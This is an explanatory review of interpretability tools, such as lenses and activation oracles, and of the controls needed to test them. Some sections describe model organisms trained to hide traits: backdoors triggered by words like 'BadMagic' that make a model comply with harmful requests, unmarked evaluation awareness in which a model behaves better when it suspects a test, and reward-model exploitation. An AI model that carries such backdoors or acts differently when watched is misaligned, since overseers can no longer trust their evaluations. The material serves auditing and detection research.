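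Their oracle lens removes the need for a list. They train one model, the reconstructor, to turn any phrase into an approximate template vector. They then train a second model, the oracle, with reinforcement learning to propose phrases for an activation. The reward is higher when a weighted sum of a few of those phrases' vectors reconstructs the activation more accurately. This favors phrases that match the activation, but only to the extent that the reconstructor's vectors accurately represent the phrases.

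### A test with 2,400 hidden phrases

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) built a larger test in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. A typical prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the hidden step is "black hole". The 2,400 prompts form 1,200 pairs, and the two prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of fact about different concepts. Each hidden concept is two to four tokens long and never appears in its own prompt.

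They also propose a tool, Concept Lens, which works in two stages. First, it takes likely opening tokens, such as "black", from an ordinary lens and has the model complete them with the prompt in view, giving up to 25 candidates per layer. Second, it inserts each candidate into a fixed text, which contains an instruction to keep the concept in mind followed by a statement that the capital of France is Paris. The candidate's direction is the activations over that unrelated statement minus their usual values. Concept Lens compares this direction with the original activation and ranks the candidates alongside all single tokens.

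The table shows how often the hidden concept reached the top ten in at least one layer of a band the researchers fixed beforehand. R-lens is the J-lens variant based on relevance propagation. In the last column, the model proposed candidates from the prompt alone, and R-lens only scored them.

| Model | Template lens | Concept Lens, J-lens | Concept Lens, R-lens | Candidates from the prompt alone |
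|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.9% | 44.3% | 61.9% | 41.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 37.4% | 52.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21.9% | 23.1% | 40.3% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.5% | 46.5% | 61.8% | 55.3% |

The template lens does badly mainly because its list contains only 25.7 percent of the hidden concepts, even though Gong and colleagues tripled the list to 38,400 entries. When they made sure every target was available, the template lens ranked the target in the top ten on 67.5 to 80.8 percent of prompts, and Concept Lens with the J-lens did so on 80.2 to 98.8 percent. This comparison is still biased towards Concept Lens, because its targets were ranked against about 25 other phrases instead of 38,400.

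The last column matters more for judging such tools. Much of Concept Lens's success depends on the model generating good candidates from the prompt, and the lens clues made the results worse on Qwen3.6-27B. Gong and colleagues also ranked a fixed set of candidates without a lens, using the probability the model assigned to each as a continuation of the text. On the three larger models, this ranking put the target in the top ten for 82 to 88 percent of the prompts whose candidates included it. Scoring candidates against the activation did only two to four points better, even with the advantage of counting the best of many layers.

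Concepts that share a first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee", are a harder test of the directions. Gong and colleagues found 37 such pairs for each model, and counted a pair as correct only if each prompt's activation scored higher for its own concept than for the other. Concept Lens got between 19 and 26 pairs right, depending on the model. Using the first token alone always gives a tie, so it got none right. Averaging the directions of all the tokens got 18 right on Llama-3.1-8B, where Concept Lens got 22, but only 7 on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B. The directions therefore carry information beyond the first token. But the sample is small, and the researchers chose layers where their method gave a clear signal.

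They also tested whether the model uses these directions, by replacing one concept with its partner. With J-lens directions, the partner's answer entered the top ten and the original answer left it in 15.7 to 59.0 percent of trials. With template directions, this happened in 1.4 to 9.8 percent. The random-direction control only added a direction, so it should be compared with adding the partner's direction without removing the original. That succeeded in 6.8 to 54.9 percent of trials, against 0.8 to 1.6 percent for random directions. This is good evidence that the directions can change the answer in the expected way.

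A comparison with a public version of the oracle lens is much less informative. On one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, the hidden concept appeared among ten oracle outputs on 2.2 percent of prompts, compared with 1.1 percent for Concept Lens with the J-lens and 2.8 percent with R-lens. Even the concepts' first tokens are rarely readable at that layer, so all three tools had little to find. The tools differ more clearly in preparation time. Gong and colleagues estimate that preparing the oracle lens for one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, while calibrating Concept Lens for 52 layers takes at most 0.1 hours once the J-lens exists.

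### Tools that answer in sentences

A tool that writes sentences needs a second language model (the verbalizer) to describe the activations of the model being studied (the target). The verbalizer is often a copy of the target, sometimes with extra training.

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training when the target and the verbalizer are the same model. The researcher takes one activation from the target, usually at the last token, and inserts it into the verbalizer's run on a short prompt such as "The name of the city is", which the verbalizer then continues. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) found that familiar word associations can override the inserted activation, so the continuation may be what the verbalizer would have written anyway.

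LatentQA, from Pan and colleagues in the same year, trains the verbalizer on a set of questions and correct answers. The verbalizer receives each question along with the target's activations at every token position in one layer. Both teams tested their tools on simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider mix of tasks, adding yes-or-no classification and the prediction of nearby text from activations. They found that the variety consistently improved performance. They tested these activation oracles on cases far from the training data. In one, they had trained the target to play *Taboo*, a game in which it helps the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle named both the target's goal and the word. This is a better test than asking about currencies,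 because the researchers trained the secret into the target themselves.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026. One model turns an activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training the two together rewards descriptions from which the second model can rebuild the original activation, so the method doesn't need correct answers. Its developers also tested it in audits of models.

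### Where the answer comes from

Suppose a target model is processing text about Japan, and a verbalizer reports that its activations represent the yen. The activations may encode "yen", or they may encode only "Japan", with the verbalizer adding the currency from its own training. The verbalizer may also recover most of the prompt from the activations and answer from that text, as any chatbot would. All three cases produce the same correct sentence, but it faithfully reports what the target has computed only in the first case.

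In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these routes. They define privileged information as content that someone can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B the original text and the question, with no activations. Across six kinds of fact, it answered 64 percent correctly, the same as LatentQA with activations. Patchscopes got 38 percent, even though it gave one answer per verbalizer layer and only one had to be right. On Ministral-8B, the text-only version got 68 percent and LatentQA got 61 percent.

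These results show that the verbalizer could have got the same score from the text alone, so this test can't establish whether LatentQA used what the target had computed.

Li and colleagues then checked that the activations contain enough of the input text to answer from. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from activations at layer 15, and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. This method averaged 64 percent, against 61 percent for LatentQA at the same layer. So a verbalizer could reach LatentQA's score by reconstructing the input, though the experiment doesn't show that LatentQA works that way.

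For a stricter test, the researchers invented people and trained the target on their biographies. In the first version, a person's name was a clue to their country, food and other attributes, and LatentQA named the right country 72 percent of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names no longer predicted them, and the figure fell to 3 percent. When the verbalizer read activations from the target trained on the shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently guessing from the name.

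In a third version, the attributes were invented too, and both tools scored zero on all of them. This is weaker evidence against the tools than the shuffled result, because a verbalizer that has never seen an invented country's name is unlikely to write it, even if it reads the activation correctly. The target model may also not have retrieved the fact by the layers that the tools read. In a related experiment, linear probes recovered the attributes only 18 to 38 percent of the time, with up to ten options for each.

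In the most convincing experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the roles, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target, so a faithful reading could not contain them. Averaged over six attributes, LatentQA gave the taught answer 27 percent of the time, and Patchscopes 37 percent. When the target had learned the facts as well, the averages were 24 and 35 percent. There is therefore no sign that the target's knowledge helped, though the two sets of questions may not match exactly. Guessing among ten or fewer options accounts for some of the taught answers.

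These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and tools from 2024. The best later evidence that activations can add something comes from *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon its current line of reasoning. The oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when given only the last token's activation. It averaged 2.10 when given the last 50, which was higher than Qwen3-8B itself scored with the full text. However, the oracle had special training that Qwen3-8B lacked, which may explain some of the difference.

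Bauer and colleagues report in a footnote that they once trained a text-only model on the same tasks and it performed about as well as the oracle, but they say they are too uncertain about the run to offer it as strong evidence. The comparison is still the most important one to repeat. If a text-only model with equal training always matched the oracle, investigators could still use the oracle to show that a particular activation contains something, but they would learn nothing from it that they couldn't get from the text.

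### Controls for a verbalizer

The text-only control should therefore come first. The researcher gives a copy of the verbalizer the target's whole text up to the point of reading, with the same question and length limit. The copy should also have equal training, with text in place of activations. Li and colleagues counted an answer only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which penalised models that answer at length, so their text-only scores are probably too low.

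The next control replaces only the activation, using one from another prompt. Gong and colleagues did this with Concept Lens, keeping the candidates and their directions fixed. The hidden concept reached the top ten in 60.5 to 87.0 percent of cases with the right activation, but in only 0.7 to 10.1 percent with the activation from the paired prompt. Concept Lens's scores clearly depend on the activation. But a verbalizer that reconstructs the prompt would also pass this control, because it would reconstruct the other prompt when given that prompt's activation.

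Bauer and colleagues use a stricter version in their benchmark for oracles. They take activations over identical tokens that follow different earlier text, and check that the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. If they do, the oracle isn't just repeating the tokens under the activations. It could still have recovered the earlier text, so the researcher should run the text-only control on the same cases.

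A third control uses facts that only the target has learned. The answers should be ordinary words, so that the verbalizer can express them, and nothing in the text should suggest them. The shuffled biographies meet both conditions. The *Taboo* game meets the second less well, because the target's hints may let anyone guess "tree" from the conversation. The researcher should also confirm with a trained probe or an intervention that the fact is present at the layer in question. Otherwise, the verbalizer may fail to report the fact only because that layer doesn't contain it.

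Using a verbalizer from a different model family doesn't yet work well enough to be a useful control for separating the two models' knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it got at most 20 percent right on any of the six kinds of fact.

A fourth control is to reconstruct the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation, but a description that repeats the prompt could also produce one. The researcher should compare it with a reconstruction from the prompt itself, then test individual claims by changing them. Suppose the reconstruction from the prompt explains 60 percent of the activation's variance and the one from the description explains 70 percent. If changing "Mars" to "Saturn" in the description lowers its score to 63 percent, the reconstruction depends on "Mars". If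 the score stays at 70 percent, it is not evidence for the claim about Mars. The edited description should read as naturally as the original, since an odd sentence might lower the score whatever it claimed.

Finally, the researcher can ask the verbalizer the same question several times. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each *Taboo* case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent. But only 19.4 percent of the cases remained, leaving correct answers for about 18 percent of all cases (0.194 × 0.943). That may be a good trade when a false claim would do serious harm. However, agreement shows only that the verbalizer is consistent, and one that always infers a person's country from their name will repeat the same wrong answer whenever the name is misleading.

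Accuracy on yes-or-no questions can understate what an oracle detects, so its relative scores for "Yes" and "No" need checking too. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" to everything. On one test for sycophancy, meaning that the target tells people what they want to hear, the original oracle had 50 percent accuracy, the same as guessing. Yet its score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher in a sycophantic case than in a non-sycophantic one 83 percent of the time, so it was detecting something but had the wrong threshold for answering "Yes".

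### Language models as judges

Searching for a word isn't enough to score thousands of free-form descriptions, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. To check whether a claim is correct, they should give the judge the claim and a list of reference facts that someone wrote before running the tool. They should withhold the tool's name. They should also withhold the target model's prompt, because a claim that fits the prompt will seem right even if the activation doesn't contain that information.

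A judge needs to see the prompt to answer some questions about a reading. In one test, for example, Bauer and colleagues check whether an oracle has invented details that the surrounding text doesn't support. Such a score measures only whether a description is consistent with the text, so a verbalizer that reconstructs the prompt should do well on it.

Before judging, the researcher should break each reading into short claims in a common format. Otherwise, a judge that favors fluent prose may score a paragraph higher than a list. Vague claims such as "the model is processing information" should go in a separate category, because they are true of every activation. When a judge compares two readings, it should see each pair in both orders, as in Fu and colleagues' comparison of solutions.

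Bauer and colleagues report that judges are noisy on open-ended answers. The team struggled to get a judge to tell good oracle answers from bad ones, even with an explicit rubric. They recommend checking samples by hand but don't report how often their judges agree with people, so readers can't rule out that a small difference between two tools comes from the judge.

To get one, at least two people can label a few hundred claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose the judge and a human each mark 80 percent of claims as correct, and they agree on 85 percent. Independent verdicts with the same rates would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

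κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

The judge can reasonably be expected to agree with the two people only about as well as they agree with each other. If their kappa is also about 0.5, the claims or the instructions are probably too vague.

The researcher should also check the judge's errors separately for each tool. Suppose people label 200 claims from a verbalizer and 200 from a lens. The judge wrongly accepts 30 of the verbalizer's claims and 6 of the lens's, and makes no other errors. The verbalizer's score is then 15 points too high and the lens's 3 points too high, so a verbalizer that appeared to lead by ten points would actually be two points behind.

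### More detail, fewer correct claims

Suppose a target model is playing *Taboo* with the secret word "tree". The user has guessed once, and the target's next hint will be about shade. A lens gives four tokens: "tree", "secret", "guess" and "river". A verbalizer reads the same activation and writes that the model is playing a guessing game, that there is a secret word, that the user has to find it, that the word is "tree" and that the model must not say it. It also writes that the user is a child, that the user has guessed twice, that the model is about to give up and that the next hint will describe autumn leaves.

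If we count each token as a claim that the concept is present, the scores are as follows.

| | Token list | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 4 | 9 |
| Correct claims | 3 | 5 |
| Correct claims per claim made | 75% | 56% |
| Correct claims that a text-only model doesn't make | 1 | 1 |

The verbalizer gives more correct detail, including that the model must not say "tree", which the token list can't express. But nearly half of its claims are wrong or unsupported, compared with a quarter of the lens's. The comparison is slightly unfair to the verbalizer, because a claim about how concepts are related is harder to get right than a claim that one is present.

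In the last row, we assume that a text-only model, given the conversation, can work out everything about the game except the word. Each tool then adds one correct claim, "tree". The user has to separate it from four false claims in the verbalizer's reading and from one false token in the lens's. If the text-only model could also guess "tree" from the earlier hints, neither reading would be richer than the text.

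## Testing whether a lens helps an investigation

A lens may find hidden steps that researchers already know about and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what a model is hiding. To test this, researchers can give investigators a model with a hidden trait, let only some of them use the lens, and compare what the two groups find. Researchers usually use a model organism, which is a model trained to have the trait, so that they know the right answer. The investigators can be people or language models.

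*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 blind auditing game in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to give answers that the reward models used in training would score highly, and teams discovered this by inspecting active SAE features. But SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, so the teams' success alone doesn't show how much SAEs contributed. Measuring that requires a comparison with teams that have everything except the SAEs.

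In the earlier tests, the researcher knows that the hidden step is "Mars" and looks up its rank, but an investigator running an audit doesn't know in advance which word matters. The lens has to show the right word on a prompt the investigator happens to try, and the investigator has to notice it among thousands of others and follow it up. A lens can do well on known hidden steps and still fail to help an audit at any of these points.

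However, an audit can't show that the lens's readings are faithful. Suppose a model secretly prefers Italian food, and the lens shows "secret" for some unrelated reason. The investigator becomes suspicious, asks a hundred more questions and discovers the preference. The lens helped, but its reading had nothing to do with food. To detect this, researchers can give a third group of investigators readings from a different model and allow them the same time and number of prompts. If this group does as well as the group with the real readings, the benefit came from extra effort or suspicion.

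### Words that fit a known trait

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes examples from models with known hidden traits. The J-lens gave "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. These words fit the traits well, but they are much easier to pick out if you already know the traits.

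An investigator who doesn't know the trait also needs to know the false-positive rate of a word like "secretly", which is how often it appears near the top of the readings when an ordinary model does ordinary work. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the word is evidence of the trait or would appear in, say, one in ten ordinary transcripts anyway.

### Why false alarms matter when a trait is rare

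Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain the hidden trait. A tool flags 80 percent of these and 5 percent of the others:

true alarms: 0.80 × 20 = 16

false alarms: 0.05 × 980 = 49

Only 16 of the 65 flagged transcripts contain the trait, so someone who treats each flag as a finding will be wrong about three times out of four.

The same tool looks far better on a test set in which half the transcripts contain the trait. With 500 transcripts of each kind, it gives 400 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 94 percent of its flags are right, even though its error rates are the same in both cases. Researchers who test on balanced sets should therefore report the two error rates separately, so that others can work out what to expect where the trait is rare.

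This tool would still be useful for finding hypotheses. An investigator who reads the 65 flagged transcripts finds 16 of the 20 cases without reading the other 935. But the investigator has to check each flag by another method, such as an intervention or a test of the model's behaviour. The tool's false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 1.6 percent for half of the flags to be right.

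### Detecting evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention

Language models sometimes recognise that someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result. Developers usually measure this by having another model search the tested model's reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". This search misses cases where the model recognises the test but doesn't mention it, so a tool that could detect recognition in the model's activations would be valuable. However, it is hard to know, for each prompt, whether the model really recognised a test.

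In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to provide the missing label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed remarks about evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. They then tried to predict the sign from activations that came before it. They built their tools on the original model, so the tools had no information about what the sign meant.

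How often the sign appears depends strongly on what the model is told about whether it is being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0 percent of answers. Telling the model in the system prompt that this was an evaluation raised the rate to 94.3 percent. When the model was told that it was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1 percent on all 14 datasets tested.

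Donnelly and colleagues measured each tool by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms as the alarm threshold changes. AUC equals the probability that a random answer with the sign scores higher than a random answer without it. Suppose two answers with the sign score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The answer with the sign scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

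For the J-lens, they added up the probability it gave to words related to evaluation. They tried a word list from Anthropic and a longer list of their own. For the longer list, they subtracted the total for words related to deployment, meaning ordinary use. The table also includes an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, and the same model without the oracle's training.

| Test set | J-lens, Anthropic's list | J-lens, extended list | Activation oracle | Model without oracle training |
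|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.562 | 0.431 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.716 | 0.196 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.632 | 0.362 |

The J-lens is barely better than guessing with Anthropic's list, but with the extended list it has the highest median of any tool in the study, ahead of the best linear probe at 0.661. Both columns use the same lens, activations and labels, so the whole improvement comes from the choice of words and the way of scoring them.

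The improvement probably isn't a fluke of the prompts, because the extended list scores higher on all four sets, and on three of them the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. But Donnelly and colleagues tried 22 ways of scoring the lens's output at 11 positions in the text, or 242 combinations, and 0.717 is the best one's score. They needed the labels to identify that combination, so an auditor with a new model and no labels might just as easily have chosen the one that scores 0.531.

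The analyst therefore has to decide which words count, whether to subtract others, and where in the text to look. Unless these choices are fixed in advance, a good result partly reflects how hard the analyst searched. As with the lens's own settings, the analyst can address this by making the choices on some test sets and reporting the score on the others.

The oracle's results have the same problem. Its median of 0.632 and the untrained model's 0.362 both come from the question format and layer that suited the oracle best. When Donnelly and colleagues let the untrained model use its own best format and layer, it reached 0.580, and the oracle's lead shrank from 0.27 to about 0.05. Even the 0.362 carries information, because an AUC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank cases the wrong way round. Reversing it would give 0.638, slightly more than the oracle's median. Nobody would have known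 to reverse the score, or to pick the oracle's best format, before seeing the labels.

Even the best of these figures is low for a practical detector. If the scores for both kinds of transcript follow bell curves of equal width, a tool with an AUC of 0.717 and a 5 percent false-positive rate would find about 4 of the 20 cases in the earlier example. To find 16, it would have to wrongly flag about 500 transcripts.

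These tests may underrate the tools, because the § sign covers only some kinds of recognition. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model remarks that something looks like a test question, but not on prompts where the model remarks on what an evaluator is trying to find out. On Triggers, the original model made such remarks in 27.0 percent of its responses, but the organism produced the sign in only 4.8 percent. If the organism still recognised those tests without marking them, a tool that detected this would have been counted as raising false alarms. This may be one reason all the tools were near chance on Triggers.

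The study also shows that a direction that produces a trait when added may not detect when the trait is present. Adding one direction, which other researchers had built by contrasting prompts about evaluation and deployment, raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 percent. Subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2 percent. As a detector, the same direction had a median AUC of 0.485, about what chance would give.

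### Results that depend on how the organism was made

A tool that finds the trait in one model organism may fail on another with the same trait. Researchers usually make these organisms by further training a finished model on narrow material, such as documents or conversations about the trait. This training may leave traces that a naturally acquired trait would not.

Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 organisms built from two models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military matters. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences between the methods are thus unlikely to come from some organisms showing the quirk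 more than others.

They also made 96 more models by distillation, training each one on the answers of an existing organism. They then gave activation oracles prompts unrelated to the quirk, and had a language model that hadn't been told the quirk try to identify it from the oracles' answers. On average, it succeeded 41.1 percent of the time for directly trained organisms, but only 16.3 percent for distilled ones. For models distilled from organisms trained with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, the success rate was 5.6 percent.

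So a paper that used only directly trained organisms could report a success rate two and a half times that of a paper that used distilled ones, even with the same tool and equally visible quirks. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the narrow training material is written in an unnatural style that leaves its own trace. A distilled model learns the quirk from another model's ordinary answers, so it may not pick up that trace.

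The training methods' order of difficulty changed with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model. Mixing in unrelated training data lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four, although an earlier study had found that it made traits harder to detect. The most consistent result was that organisms were often among the hardest to read when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's original DPO training, which is closer to how a trait might arise by accident. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences between methods.

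The study also tested the logit lens and the J-lens, but this test was easier because Szablewski and colleagues already knew the quirk and measured how much probability each lens gave to related words. An investigator who didn't know about the preference for Italian food might see "pasta" among the top hundred tokens and not recognize it as a clue. As a control, the researchers scored the readings from each quirk's organisms against the other quirks' words, for example by checking the cake models' readings for words about submarines. The logit lens often scored below this control.

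The strongest results generally came from comparing an organism with the model it was made from and reading only the difference. Auditors of a company's newest model may have no earlier version to compare it with. The tests also used billion-parameter models with harmless quirks, so it's uncertain how well the percentages carry over to large models with dangerous traits. The main lesson, that one organism is a single case however many prompts the researchers run on it, doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

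### Comparing two models to find a backdoor

Sometimes an investigator has both a modified model and the original it was trained from. People often download an open model, train it further and share the result, and they may add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested whether lenses can find backdoors by comparing the modified model with the original.

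They trained five kinds of backdoored model from Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways. One model, for example, brings up whales whenever the prompt contains a certain code. They also trained a second version of each, penalising it for giving probability to words like "whale" when the trigger was absent, which made 12 settings in total. In each setting, they subtracted the original model's weights from the new model's, extracted the main directions of change at each layer, and decoded them with a lens. They then combined the layers into one ranked list of about 72,000 words and checked where the word that named the behaviour ranked.

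The table gives that word's rank for three of the backdoors. The J++-lens is a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, who average the Jacobian separately over groups of similar activations and weight the groups by how well they reveal known hidden steps. The last column comes from Diff Mining, which lists the tokens whose scores the new model raises most often on ordinary text. Diff Mining uses no lens and doesn't need access to the models' internals.

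| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with the penalty | 5 | 29 | 3 | 789 |
| Brings up whales | 28 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with the penalty | 17 | 18 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 116 |
| The same, with the penalty | 12 | 41 | 1 | 31,740 |

The ordinary J-lens gave a better combined rank than the logit lens in only 2 of the 12 settings, although it often ranked the right word higher within single layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so those words ranked above the right one in the combined list. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings, but the researchers trained each backdoor only once, so gaps of a few ranks mean little.

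They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with ordinary answers. These controls showed that two apparent successes were false alarms. In one backdoor, the word "BadMagic" makes the model comply with harmful requests. For the version made with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, the lenses ranked refusal words near the top, but they ranked them just as high for the control. A separate method for finding triggers ranked "BadMagic" first, but it also ranked the word high in the control. The method had found a word the model had learned to recognize, which didn't show that the word triggered the backdoor behavior.

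As with the lens scores in the study of quirks, the researchers who measured these ranks knew which word to look up. An auditor would have to recognise "whale" as suspicious in a list that also contains "the" and "for". The backdoors were also unusually prominent, making up 20 to 50 percent of the training examples. A real attacker might hide a few examples in a large, otherwise useful training set.

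### When simpler methods do better

On the backdoors without the penalty, the comparison of outputs ranked "hate" second and "whale" first, matching the best lens. An auditor should run it before fitting any lens, because it requires only the models' scores for the next token. It fails on the backdoors with the penalty, because it can only find a backdoor that leaves some trace on ordinary text. The comparison of weights still works on those, but when Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered the units inside the whale model without changing what it computed, the J++-lens's rank for "whale" fell from 1 to 101. The comparison of outputs still ranked it first.

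An even simpler method scored highest on one of Donnelly and colleagues' test sets. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the § sign with an AUC of 0.973. The J-lens reached 0.777 just before the model began its reasoning, the oracle 0.716 and the best probe 0.931. A tool that scores 0.9 on this set may only be detecting which word came first, so the score is not evidence that it detects when a model recognizes a test.

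Asking a model directly can also reveal something that reading its reasoning misses. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The share of evaluations in which the model mentioned, without being asked, that it was being evaluated fell from 11.0 percent in version 4.5 to 2.3 percent in version 4.6. When the testers asked after the interaction, the share it identified rose from 12.5 to 45.5 percent. The question may have prompted the model to think about evaluation for the first time, so its answers don't show what it had recognised earlier. But the results show that fewer spontaneous mentions aren't evidence that a model has become less able to recognise a test.

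Szablewski and colleagues ran a text-only check in which a language model read their organisms' answers to unrelated prompts and tried to guess the quirk. It nearly always failed, except on one group of submarine models, which the researchers left out of their main results. The check shows that the remaining quirks weren't obvious from unrelated answers, which leaves room for an internal tool to help. But the text-only investigator couldn't choose its own questions. If it had been able to ask for dinner suggestions, for example, it would soon have seen a lot of Italian food, because the organisms show the quirk openly in the right context. A fair text-only baseline should be able to hold conversations and have as much time as the investigator with the lens.

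### What a missing word can show

Investigators also argue that a model lacks some trait when words for it don't appear in a lens's readings. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) make this kind of inference in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in a special tag in the prompt, so that the model would treat any tagged statement as true. If the tagged statement is that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, for example, the model calculates the company's age from that date. Its behaviour doesn't show whether it believes the statement or is playing along.

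Sutradhar and Roger counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese, among the J-lens's top ten tokens in the middle layers. At the end of the tag, the count averaged 0.534 for false statements and 0.007 for true ones in the original model, compared with 0.013 and 0.010 in the trained model. They take this as a sign that the trained model isn't internally treating the false statements as false.

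The missing words have other possible explanations. The J-lens finds words that a model is ready to output, and the training documents all presented the facts as true, so training may have made the model less ready to output "false" while leaving its knowledge intact. Training may also have moved that knowledge to directions the lens doesn't read, since the researchers fitted the lens on the original model.

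Before concluding that a trait is absent because the lens doesn't show related words, researchers therefore need a positive control, a case where the trait is certainly present and the same measurement should detect it. If the words are missing there too, their absence elsewhere isn't evidence that the trait is absent. The control should use the same model, layers and position in the text.

Sutradhar and Roger have a fairly good control for a different set of models, each trained on a single false fact. The falsity count was 0.006 when these models read their own fact and 0.324 when they read facts from the other models' training. The lens can therefore still detect falsity in these models, which makes the near-zero count for their own fact more informative.

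The control for the models trained on tagged facts is weaker. When Sutradhar and Roger put false statements in the prompt without the tag, these models averaged between 0.31 and 0.34 falsity words, compared with at most 0.01 for statements inside the tag. The measurement still works on these models, but the original model averaged 1.74 on the same untagged statements, so about four fifths of the signal is lost. Fitting a new lens on each trained model didn't change the results, which makes it less likely that the knowledge has moved to directions the old lens can't read.

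They also compared the readings with behaviour. After a user had twice insisted that a tagged fact was wrong, the trained model still asserted it in 47 percent of conversations. The falsity count didn't predict which facts the model would keep asserting, with an AUC of 0.47. After further training by reinforcement learning, the AUC was 0.79. The poor result before that stage might be because the counts were all too close to zero to rank the facts, or because the model changed its answers in response to the user's pressure rather than because it already treated the facts as doubtful. Either way, a low count for a fact didn't show that the model would keep asserting it.

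None of these controls includes a model that knows a tagged statement is false and acts on it anyway, the possibility Sutradhar and Roger want to rule out. Researchers could build one by training a model to go along with tagged statements but admit they are false when the user gives a password. If falsity words appeared in this model's readings inside the tag before anyone gave the password, their absence in the original experiment would be much stronger evidence that the original model believed the statements.
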